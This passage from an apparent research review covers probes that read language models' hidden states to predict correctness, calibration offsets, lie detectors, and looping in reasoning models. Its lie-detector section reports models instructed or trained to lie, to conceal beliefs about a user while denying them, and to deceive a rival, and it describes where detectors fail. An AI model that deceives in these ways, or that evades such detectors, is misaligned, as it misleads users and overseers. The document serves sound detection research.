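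The probe did worse on sentences that the model had written itself. Its accuracy was at most 64%, and it called about 70% of the sentences true. Part of the problem was a badly placed cut-off, since the AUC was as high as 0.76 and raising the cut-off lifted accuracy to 71%.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, improved the method by reading the hidden state at the token that contains the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. These are AUCs for detecting errors in answers that two models wrote freely:

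| Method | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Lowest raw score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe on the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probe rarely beat the output scores on datasets it was not trained on. The researchers concluded that models have several signals of correctness tied to particular skills, not one general signal. They also drew 30 answers to each question and had the probe choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some kinds of question where the model had no preference for the right answer. They took this as evidence that a model can encode the right answer and still write a wrong one.

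A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model checking its answer, such as detecting that a question is hard or that a sentence sounds implausible. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved on features of the prompt by at most about 3 percentage points when predicting correctness, and by 7.4 points when predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. The paper reasonably explains that the hidden states must contain the decision to refuse, since the model makes it, while correctness depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent.

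In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a correctness signal could improve a model's work by steering a code-writing model along a direction that separated working programs from broken ones. The model solved 15 of 30 tasks without steering, 14 when steered towards "working" and 5 when steered towards "broken". Their correctness probe was also only slightly better than the model's output probabilities in one model (AUC 0.842 against 0.838), and it was worse in another (0.677 against 0.703).

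### A model that always answered yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) provide the clearest comparison of the three methods in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They gave a model a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to say in one word, YES or NO, whether the conclusion followed. The 600 problems covered 30 patterns of logical argument, each written out on 20 topics.

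Each problem appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one, which made 1,200 trials. The two conclusions differed by a single change of meaning. Most changes made a positive statement negative or the reverse, and some swapped two names, which left the words the same. The pairs therefore look alike but have exact labels, and the answer is always a single word, so its length and style provide no clues.

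Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to 503 further false conclusions that the researchers generated with fixed rules, and changing the order of the options made no difference.

The researchers then trained a probe on 29 of the 30 argument patterns, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each pattern. The probe reached an AUC of 0.964, and the model's own YES/NO margin, which required no training, reached 0.887. The output scores already contained most of the information the probe found, although the written answers contained none of it.

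Part of the probe's success came from the conclusion alone, not from checking the logic. A probe on hidden states from the conclusion, with the premises removed, still reached an AUC of 0.817, against 0.962 with them. False conclusions often sound less plausible, especially negated ones, which the conclusion-only probe detected with an AUC of 0.933. For false conclusions that swapped the roles of two things, the AUC was 0.592 with the conclusion alone and 0.915 with the full input, so in those cases, at least, the hidden states reflected a comparison with the premises.

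### The threshold offset

The model failed because all its margins were on the same side of zero. Suppose a true conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and its false partner 2.5. The model gives YES a probability of 97% for the first and 92% for the second, so it answers YES to both, even though the true conclusion has the higher margin. With a cut-off of 2.93 instead of zero, it would get both right.

The threshold offset measures how far the margins as a group are from the point where the answer changes. It is the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins:

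$$\text{offset} = \frac{\mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

For Qwen3-0.6B, a typical margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues corrected for this by holding out each of the 30 argument patterns in turn and applying the cut-off that worked best on the other 29. That cut-off was about 2.93 every time, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the cut-off at the median margin also gave 81%. This method needs no labelled answers, but the tester must know that half the conclusions are true.

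The correction does not transfer well between prompts. A cut-off set on one phrasing of the question gave 77% to 83% accuracy on phrasings with similar offsets, but 63% to 75% where the offsets differed by about two standard deviations. A tester should therefore reset the cut-off for each prompt.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. The offset fell from +4.64 to +0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%. The margin's AUC barely changed (0.880 to 0.893), so the examples seem to have shifted the margins more than they improved the model's judgement. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90%, higher than any cut-off on the original margins achieved, which suggests that reasoning added computation.

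Larger models had much smaller offsets:

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a corrected cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. This is a formatting failure, and moving a cut-off fixes it only if the tester reads the margin directly.

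The researchers also varied the wording, answer labels and order of options across five models from three families. In the 90 combinations whose labels had a natural meaning, accuracy fell as the offset moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Beyond about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance even when the margin ranked the answers well. Arbitrary labels, such as "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, could instead reverse the ranking. With one order of options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards, which no cut-off could fix.

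### The maze control

A method for detecting a model's signal of its own correctness is useful only if it doesn't find one everywhere, so Villuri and colleagues built a task in which the signal might be absent. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the candidate conclusion states where it ends up. If the ant moves 3 units left and 2 up, "(−3, 2)" is true and "(1, −1)" is false. Every false position was the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone could not show that it was wrong. A probe given only the candidate scored exactly 0.500.

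Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, both barely above chance, apparently because the paths were too long for the model to follow without writing out its steps. On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704, so the hidden states contained some information that was mostly absent from the output scores.

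### Telling miscalibrated, concealed and absent signals apart

The researchers turned these comparisons into a test for cases where a model's written answers are no better than chance:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new cut-off or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
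| Absent | Low | Low | Better reasoning or further training |

On the logic task, the 0.6B model's problem was mainly miscalibration. The probe beat the margin by 0.076, which suggests that a small part of the signal was concealed. That lead shrank to 0.010 in the 4B model and 0.008 in the 8B model. The signal was absent in the long mazes and closest to being concealed in the short mazes.

The categories have no fixed boundaries, and real results can mix them. "Absent" means only that a simple linear probe found nothing where the researchers looked. The reversed margins with arbitrary labels need a separate diagnosis, because the information reaches the output with the wrong sign. The evidence comes from artificial English problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers also did not steer the hidden states to confirm that the offset causes the failure.

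A tester could apply the same method to the pencil problems by asking whether each version gives enough information to find the answer. If the margin is higher for the complete problems than for their incomplete versions, but the model answers yes to both, the tester should try a new cut-off before building a probe. Even if the margin separated the two perfectly, that would not show that the model applies the same judgement when someone just asks it to solve the problem.

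### Why freely written answers mislead

Most earlier work, including Orgad and colleagues', probed models that wrote their own answers. When Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions to their logic problems, the probes again seemed to predict correctness. They then trained a classifier on ten visible features of the answers, such as length, format and completeness. With labels based on keyword matching, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.870 on new argument patterns, compared with 0.856 for the probe.

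Labels from two language-model judges widened the gap between the visible features and the hidden states. For the 4B model, the visible features reached 0.947 under a strict standard of correctness, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so many errors were recognizable from the shape of the answer. The keyword labels were a further problem because they depended partly on wording that was also available to the probe. They counted 15.7% of answers as correct, compared with 5.5% under the judges' strict standard.

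These were small models that failed in an obvious way. Visible features may do much worse on fluent but wrong answers, like an invented "5" in a complete sentence. Still, the result means that a probe on freely written answers needs two baselines, one built from visible features and one from output probabilities.

### Predicting correctness before an answer appears

One way around this problem is to read the hidden states before the model produces an answer. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on the first few tokens of reasoning about maths problems, hoping that software could use them to stop reasoning early. The AUC was 0.84 after four tokens, and the best baseline using length and the spread of next-token probabilities stayed well below that.

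But half the problems were easy and half were hard, and the main model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. Knowing only which group a problem belongs to would give an AUC of about 0.77, so much of the early signal could reflect difficulty.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran a more careful version on a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through its layers four times. The questions gave facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. In an earlier version of the study, the probe used everything up to the line marked as the final answer. An audit found that 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe could have been evaluating an answer already given instead of predicting one.

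The new test used only the first 48 tokens of each response, and only responses that had not stated an answer by that point. Kirin fixed the procedure before generating the data. The probe's AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features. Because every excerpt was cut to the same length, the surface features were only the average and lowest token probabilities.

That weak baseline accounts for much of the gap. On 1,164 new and harder questions, Kirin added six facts about each question, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof:

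| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities alone | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states alone | 0.683 |
| All of them | 0.734 |

Adding the hidden states improved the stronger baseline by 0.053 (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.109), so the gain could be zero. This baseline is somewhat unfair to the probe because one of the six facts it uses is the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question.

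Comparing two responses to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation. The probe scored the correct response higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, which is evidence that it detects something beyond difficulty, but a simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%. The probe's signal also seems to follow how soon the model will commit to an answer. Across 237 pairs, the probe picked the correct response 76% of the time when the wrong one reached its answer first, and 52% otherwise. The same kind of comparison gave 53% on GSM8K and 57% on a second version of the model, and neither result was distinguishable from chance.

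Kirin also tried seven ways of steering the model with directions related to correctness, and none reliably produced better answers. Probes were more useful for deciding which finished answers to accept. On the logic questions, a probe scored the reasoning up to the final-answer line, and the model abstained on the 30% of answers with the lowest scores. Of the remaining answers, 92.6% were right, compared with 88.4% when the answers were selected using surface features. The 48-token probe had no measurable benefit for abstention once a tester could count how many of the model's four finished answers agreed.

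## Checking what the correctness signal follows

Ordinary test items rarely show whether a probe follows correctness or something that usually comes with it, such as familiar wording, an easy question or the model's confidence in its answer. A tester can separate these by changing the wording, training a second probe on another model's hidden states, and scoring wrong answers that the model judges to be right.

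### Changing the wording and keeping the meaning

The pencil problem has the same answer if it contains a typo or appears in French, so a signal that tracks correctness should still track it after either change. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests this on ten models from four families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. It uses Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences and question-and-answer pairs from three benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

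The researchers added typos and stray punctuation, put words in an odd order, and translated the text into French and Spanish. They also negated the sentences, which reverses the true or false label but still tests the same fact.

To compare these changes on one scale, they measured how unusual each version looked to the model. Perplexity does this by averaging the model's surprise at each of the $N$ tokens $u_i$ in a text:

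$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right\}$$

If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. If a typo cuts the last probability to 1/100, the perplexity rises to about 6.3. Perplexity seems to be a fair stand-in for how far a text lies from the training data. For one OLMo model, whose training data is public, perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with a measure of how often the text's six-token sequences occur in that data.

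On the original true and false sentences, Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 with all three methods tested: a linear probe, a small neural-network probe, and Kadavath and colleagues' method of asking the model whether a statement is correct. Across the four datasets, the neural-network probe started between 0.75 and 0.98. The researchers then fitted a line to AUC against average perplexity, where a more negative slope means faster decay:

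| Model | Method | Dataset | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neural-network probe | True and false sentences | −0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Linear probe | True and false sentences | −0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Asking the model | True and false sentences | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neural-network probe | OpenBookQA | −0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neural-network probe | MMLU | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neural-network probe | True and false sentences | −1.53 |
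| Gemma 3 4B | Neural-network probe | True and false sentences | −0.07 |

The paper calls these slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor cannot fall below −1. The slopes are useful for comparing rows but shouldn't be read as the AUC lost per unit of perplexity. Gemma 3 4B showed no clear decay, since its slope was about one standard error from zero.

The correctness signal weakened even on questions the model answered correctly. When the researchers repeated the analysis on only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right, the AUC started higher but fell at least as fast. The neural-network probe's slope was −0.67 on these questions and −0.53 on the full set. A model can therefore answer a benchmark question correctly while its hidden states separate true from false poorly once the wording changes.

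Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each changed version of the data, so the decay cannot come from a probe that had merely learned the old wording. In earlier work, probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. The retrained hidden-state probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals, so the information was still there and the older probes had missed it. Translation, by contrast, lowered the AUC without measurably raising perplexity, so unusual wording cannot fully explain the decay.

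Two studies tested their original probes on paraphrases and got very different results. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examined models trained to answer incorrectly. A direction for honesty had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions and 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased ones. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe still reached 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions. Those paraphrases only put a stock phrase such as "Simply put" before the same answer, a much easier test than rewording the question.

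A tester should score reworded items with both the original probe and a probe trained on reworded examples. If only the original probe fails, more varied training data may fix it. If both fail, the signal has weakened.

### Comparing with another model's hidden states

Most models find the same questions hard, so a probe that only recognizes difficulty reveals little about what one particular model knows. A second probe can test for this if it is trained to predict the same model's correctness from a different model's hidden states. If the second probe is equally accurate, the first has found nothing specific to its own model.

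*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) made comparisons of this kind across five model families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own correctness. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found the same for behavior more generally. It trained two 8-billion-parameter models on claims about their own behavior and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as that model predicted its own.

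In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons can hide a real advantage. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics, reading the hidden states at the end of the question, before the model answered. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states did not reliably predict its correctness better than another model's did. Gemma's were slightly better for its own factual answers, but they were usually also the best external predictor of the other models' correctness, which suggests they were generally more informative.

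The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions. If two models match in this way on 80 of 100 questions, a probe on the second model that perfectly predicts that model's correctness will also be right about the first model on those 80. It will do this without any information about the first model, and it will be wrong about the first model on the other 20.

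The researchers therefore trained the probes on all the questions but scored them only where the two models disagreed. Training only on the disagreements would have spoiled the test, because on those questions one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, and a probe could learn to reverse the other model's signal.

On factual questions, each model's own hidden states now beat the best external ones in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was about 5%, measured as the share of the remaining room for improvement that the model's own probe closed:

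$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{external}}}{1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{external}}}$$

The gain in raw AUC was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 for the three original models in a version of the test that included a fourth, larger model. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the 0.034 gain closed 6.8% of the gap to a perfect AUC, which implies that the external probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. A tester could not base abstention on a score that weak. The subset also puts the external probe at a disadvantage, because anything it has learned about its own model's success pushes it toward the wrong prediction on every item. The result is better evidence that private information exists than of how much there is.

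In mathematics, the model's own probe had no advantage, even where the models disagreed. The external probes matched it on one dataset and often beat it on the other.

Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much of the signal came from a question's topic. They gave the model only the names and nouns from each question and trained probes on the result. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' margin above chance on the three factual sets, and 76% on MATH, a set of competition problems. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems like the pencil problem, they did no better than chance. A probe on factual questions may therefore rely heavily on whether the model is familiar with the people and things in the question.

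### Separating being right from believing oneself right

A model usually judges its correct answers to be correct. Researchers who train a probe on right and wrong answers may therefore end up with a probe for the model's opinion of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separates the two by sorting answers into four cells:

| | Model endorses its answer | Model rejects its answer |
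|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

To fill the cells, Lu had each model answer every question eight times and kept the questions that drew both right and wrong answers. For each question, Lu picked one right and one wrong answer and asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers. Because both answers in a pair came from the same question, question difficulty could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

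Lu read the hidden states at the last token of the answer, before the model saw the question about its belief. Writing $\mu_A$ for the average hidden state in cell A, and so on, the direction for self-judgement is

$$W_{\text{self}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\right]$$

and the direction for correctness is

$$W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\right]$$

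The first direction compares endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed, and the second compares right with wrong answers while holding endorsement fixed. Comparing only right, endorsed answers with wrong, rejected ones gives $\mu_A-\mu_D$, the sum of the two directions.

In Lu's example, a model says that 14 × 14 is 197 and gives "yes" a probability of 0.86 when asked whether this is right. The answer is 196, so 197 belongs in cell C. Now imagine hidden states of only two numbers, where the first rises by 1 for a right answer and falls by 1 for a wrong one, and the second rises or falls by 2 with endorsement. The formulas give $W_{\text{self}} = (0, 4)$, $W_{\text{correct}} = (2, 0)$ and a mixed direction of $(2, 4)$. To score an answer, multiply its hidden state by the direction number by number and add the results:

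| Answer | Hidden state | Mixed score | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196, endorsed (A) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| 196, rejected (B) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| 197, endorsed (C) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |
| 197, rejected (D) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |

The mixed direction scores the endorsed 197 well above the rejected 196. This failure is hard to see if most test answers fall in cells A and D. Suppose 100 answers are split into 70 in A, 5 in B, 10 in C and 15 in D. A probe that detects only endorsement would have a respectable AUC of about 0.77 for correctness, but it would accept all 10 of the wrong answers that the model endorses.

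Lu tested four models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and on questions about which actor played a film role. The models often endorsed wrong answers in this sample. Qwen2.5 7B endorsed 1,719 of its 2,307 wrong mathematics answers. On the film questions, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 1,853 of its 2,780 right answers. Lu chose these questions because the models were inconsistent on them, so the figures do not represent ordinary use.

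The main test fitted the directions on one subject and applied them to cells B and C of the other:

| Model | Self-judgement, maths to films | Self-judgement, films to maths | Correctness, maths to films | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.750 | 0.670 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.823 | 0.572 | 0.222 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
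| OLMo 3 7B | 0.928 | 0.776 | 0.167 | 0.441 |

Only the self-judgement direction carried over to a new subject, and it did so every time. In cells B and C, an answer is right exactly when the model rejects it, so an AUC of 0.300 for correctness is equivalent to 0.700 for endorsement. In the new subject, the supposed correctness direction was mostly picking out answers the model endorsed. Lu found the same pattern on MMLU and TruthfulQA without fitting anything on either dataset, and it remained after adjusting for response length and probability.

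Lu also left endorsement out of the training labels and fitted a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of wrong answers from that of right ones. In all eight transfers, this direction still ranked wrong answers that were endorsed above right answers that were rejected, with AUCs of 0.567 to 0.874.

This fits Kumaran's finding about stated confidence and commitment. To find out whether a probe follows correctness or endorsement, a tester can ask the model about each answer in a separate turn and report the probe's AUC on cells B and C alone.

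### What lie detectors follow

Lie detectors face a similar problem. They are usually probes meant to detect when a model states something it "believes" to be false. Researchers often train them on models instructed to lie, so a probe may learn to detect the instruction instead. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. The 8,916 responses came from three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

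Most of the probes did well when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character. But in that setup the instructions alone reveal which answers are false. The researchers therefore put the true and false answers after the same character instructions, which removes that clue.

They also built three tests in which truth runs against something a probe might follow instead. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer more probable. In the persona-belief test, the model played a character who privately held the false belief. In the compliance test, only the false answer obeyed a formatting rule: asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's two possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]". These are AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

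| How the researchers trained the probe | Different instructions | Same instructions | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
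| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test. All but one scored below chance on the compliance test, and the remaining probe ranked answers backwards on two of the other tests.

The new probe was also trained on simple facts, but its training data included questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed its training so that it would pass them. Its score of 0.976 when both answers followed the same character instructions is more impressive. The list of possible confusions is probably incomplete. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instructions.

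A probe can score far below chance on the truth even when the truth is still readable from the model's hidden states. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a model to report a secret bit correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit always matches the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained only on those conversations cannot learn which of the two to follow. On rival conversations, such a probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The second probe had about twice as much training data. It may also have read a retained copy of the prompt, which stated the bit.

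These results suggest a practical fix, which is to include training examples where truth is separated from the features that usually accompany it. This requires labelled examples of the failure, which a developer may not have if the model has not yet been caught lying.

### How far the failures reach

The evidence against correctness signals has limits, because the small factual advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found is hard to dismiss as noise. It appeared with both linear and neural-network probes. It was near zero in early layers and grew with depth, as expected if it came from the model recalling facts. A fourth model, with 32 billion parameters, showed it on two of the three factual datasets.

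Probes can also be useful within one subject. Orgad and colleagues' probes detected errors well on data like their training data, and a developer who wants abstention on one kind of question may not need a signal that transfers. Correctness and endorsement will probably agree for most answers there, but wrong answers that the model endorses are still a problem. When Lu fitted and tested directions within the same subject, the self-judgement direction had AUCs of 0.649 to 0.915 on cells B and C. The correctness direction beat chance in only one of eight cases, Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics. Lu's directions are simple differences between averages, so a more flexible probe trained on labelled conflicts might do better.

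The models in these studies were also small or mid-sized by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters in Lu's study and about 70 billion in the others. Villuri and colleagues found a smaller threshold offset in larger models, and correctness signals might become cleaner too. Haller and colleagues had mixed results on the true and false sentences. Asking the model held up better under rewording at 70 billion parameters (slope −0.37) than at 8 billion (−0.64), but the hidden-state probes decayed faster in the larger model.

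*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the widest comparison by model size, tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters that had been instructed to lie. All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. Size may therefore help detection when models lie because they were instructed to.

The researchers then trained two 27-billion-parameter models to hide something, for instance to treat the user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that used hidden states or output probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65, down from between 0.81 and 0.85. A separate model that read the reasoning traces scored 0.82, partly because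 the researchers had kept only examples whose traces revealed the hidden belief. They did not repeat this test on models of other sizes, so it is unclear whether scale would help detect lying that comes from training.

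## Checking whether a model ends its output at the right point

A reasoning-trained model that has solved the pencil problem still has to close its trace, write "4" and produce the stop token. It may never stop, stop long after finding the answer, or stop before it has one. These faults have different causes, so a tester should measure them separately:

| Fault | On the complete pencil problem | What to measure |
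|---|---|---|
| Never ending | Repeats "12 × 8 = 96" until it reaches the length limit | Share of outputs that reach the limit, and how many of those repeat themselves |
| Ending late | Finds 4, then rechecks it for another 2,000 tokens | Share of the trace written after the final answer first appears |
| Ending early | Stops at 96 without dividing by 24 | Gain in accuracy when the model has to keep reasoning |

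An output that reaches the length limit may be stuck, or the solution may need a longer output. Rerunning a sample with a higher limit helps tell the two apart.

### When a next-token predictor is certain to end

A next-token predictor can give positive probability to endless output even though its probabilities add up to 1 at every step. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model defines a probability distribution over finite texts only if its output ends with probability 1.

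Let $s_t$ be the probability of the stop token at step $t$, given that the model has not stopped earlier. The chance that it is still writing after $n$ steps is the product of the factors $1-s_t$ up to that point. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, show that a model ends with probability one exactly when some $s_t$ equals 1 or the $s_t$ add up to infinity. The stop token can therefore become rarer and rarer as the output grows, as long as its probability does not fall too fast. Two of their examples, with $t$ starting at 1 in the first line and at 0 in the second, show the difference:

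$$s_t=\frac{1}{t+1}:\qquad \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34\cdots\tfrac{n}{n+1}=\tfrac{1}{n+1}\to 0$$

$$s_t=\frac{1}{e^t+1}:\qquad 0.50\cdot0.73\cdot0.88\cdot0.95\cdots\to 0.30$$

The first model's outputs always end, though one in a thousand is still going after 999 steps. The second model always has some chance of stopping, but that chance shrinks so quickly that about 30% of its outputs never end.

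In another of their examples, a model can get stuck in a loop. After the letter "a", it writes "a" again with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1, and otherwise writes "b". After "b" it can only write "b", so the output ends only if the model stops before writing "b", which has probability $0.1/(1-0.7)=1/3$.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, earlier gave a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary. If a model's hidden states cannot grow without limit, the stop token's probability always stays above some positive floor $\xi$. The chance that the output continues past $t$ steps is then at most $(1-\xi)^t$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows. Du and colleagues prove that the output of every Transformer with a fixed number of layers ends with probability one. Nearly all current language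 models are Transformers, so endless output has probability zero for them when the software samples from the model's full set of probabilities.

This guarantee is weak because the stop token's minimum probability can be tiny. If the probability stayed at one in a million, the model would still be writing after 30,000 tokens 97% of the time.

The guarantee also fails under most common decoding rules. Besides greedy decoding, these include top-k sampling, which draws from the $k$ most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest group of top tokens whose total probability passes a cut-off. If the stop token always ranks below the tokens that the rule considers, the software never picks it. Welleck and colleagues prove that this can happen by constructing a model that always ranks the stop token last. The model ends with probability one when the software samples from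 all tokens, but it runs forever under any rule that drops even the least likely token.

They then measured how often trained models run on, using the non-termination ratio, the share of outputs at least as long as a chosen limit $L$. The limit should be far longer than a normal output. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, further on Wikipedia passages and gave it the first ten tokens of each test passage. With greedy decoding, 37.91% of its continuations reached 500 tokens. A variant whose stop probability rises at every step reduced this to zero, but its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 20.92 to 27.25, so it predicted text less well. A simpler fix, for sampling rules that limit the candidate tokens, is to always keep the stop token among them.

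### Counting loops

Keeping the stop token among the candidates does not prevent a model from repeating itself for a long time before it stops. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, use a deliberately strict rule that counts an output as looping if some string of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. A looser rule, a string of 10 tokens appearing 10 times, raised the share of outputs counted as looping from 4% to 49% for the model QwQ-32B. They read the additional outputs that the looser rule flagged across several models, and nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression. The strict rule probably undercounts, because it misses loops in which the model keeps making the same point in different words.

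They ran nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. These are some of the looping rates under greedy decoding:

| Model | Parameters | Outputs that loop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
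| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 (student of QwQ-32B) | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 (student of QwQ-32B) | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher) | 32 billion | 4% |

A distilled model, or student, learns from the outputs of another model, its teacher. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop about as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues take the gap between the student's 30% and the teacher's 4% as evidence that the students' learning errors cause most of the loops. The smallest OpenThinker3 model also looped more on harder problems, on 51% of its attempts at the hardest and 13% at the easiest.

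Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models showed the opposite pattern and looped more on easy problems. The researchers read the outputs and found that these models often solved the problem, presented the answer, and then repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" without stopping. The models had more chances to reach that point on easy problems. A tester who counts loops should also record whether the answer came first, because a loop after a correct answer needs a different fix from a loop partway through the work.

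### Why a hard step can lead to a loop

Pipis and colleagues give a simple mathematical account in their Proposition 3.1. Suppose there are $n$ situations, all equally common in the training text. In situation $i$, the next step in the text is a hard step $a_i$ with probability $1-p$ and an easy step $a_0$ with probability $p$. The hard step differs in each situation, like the next line of a particular proof, while the easy step is always the same, like restating the question.

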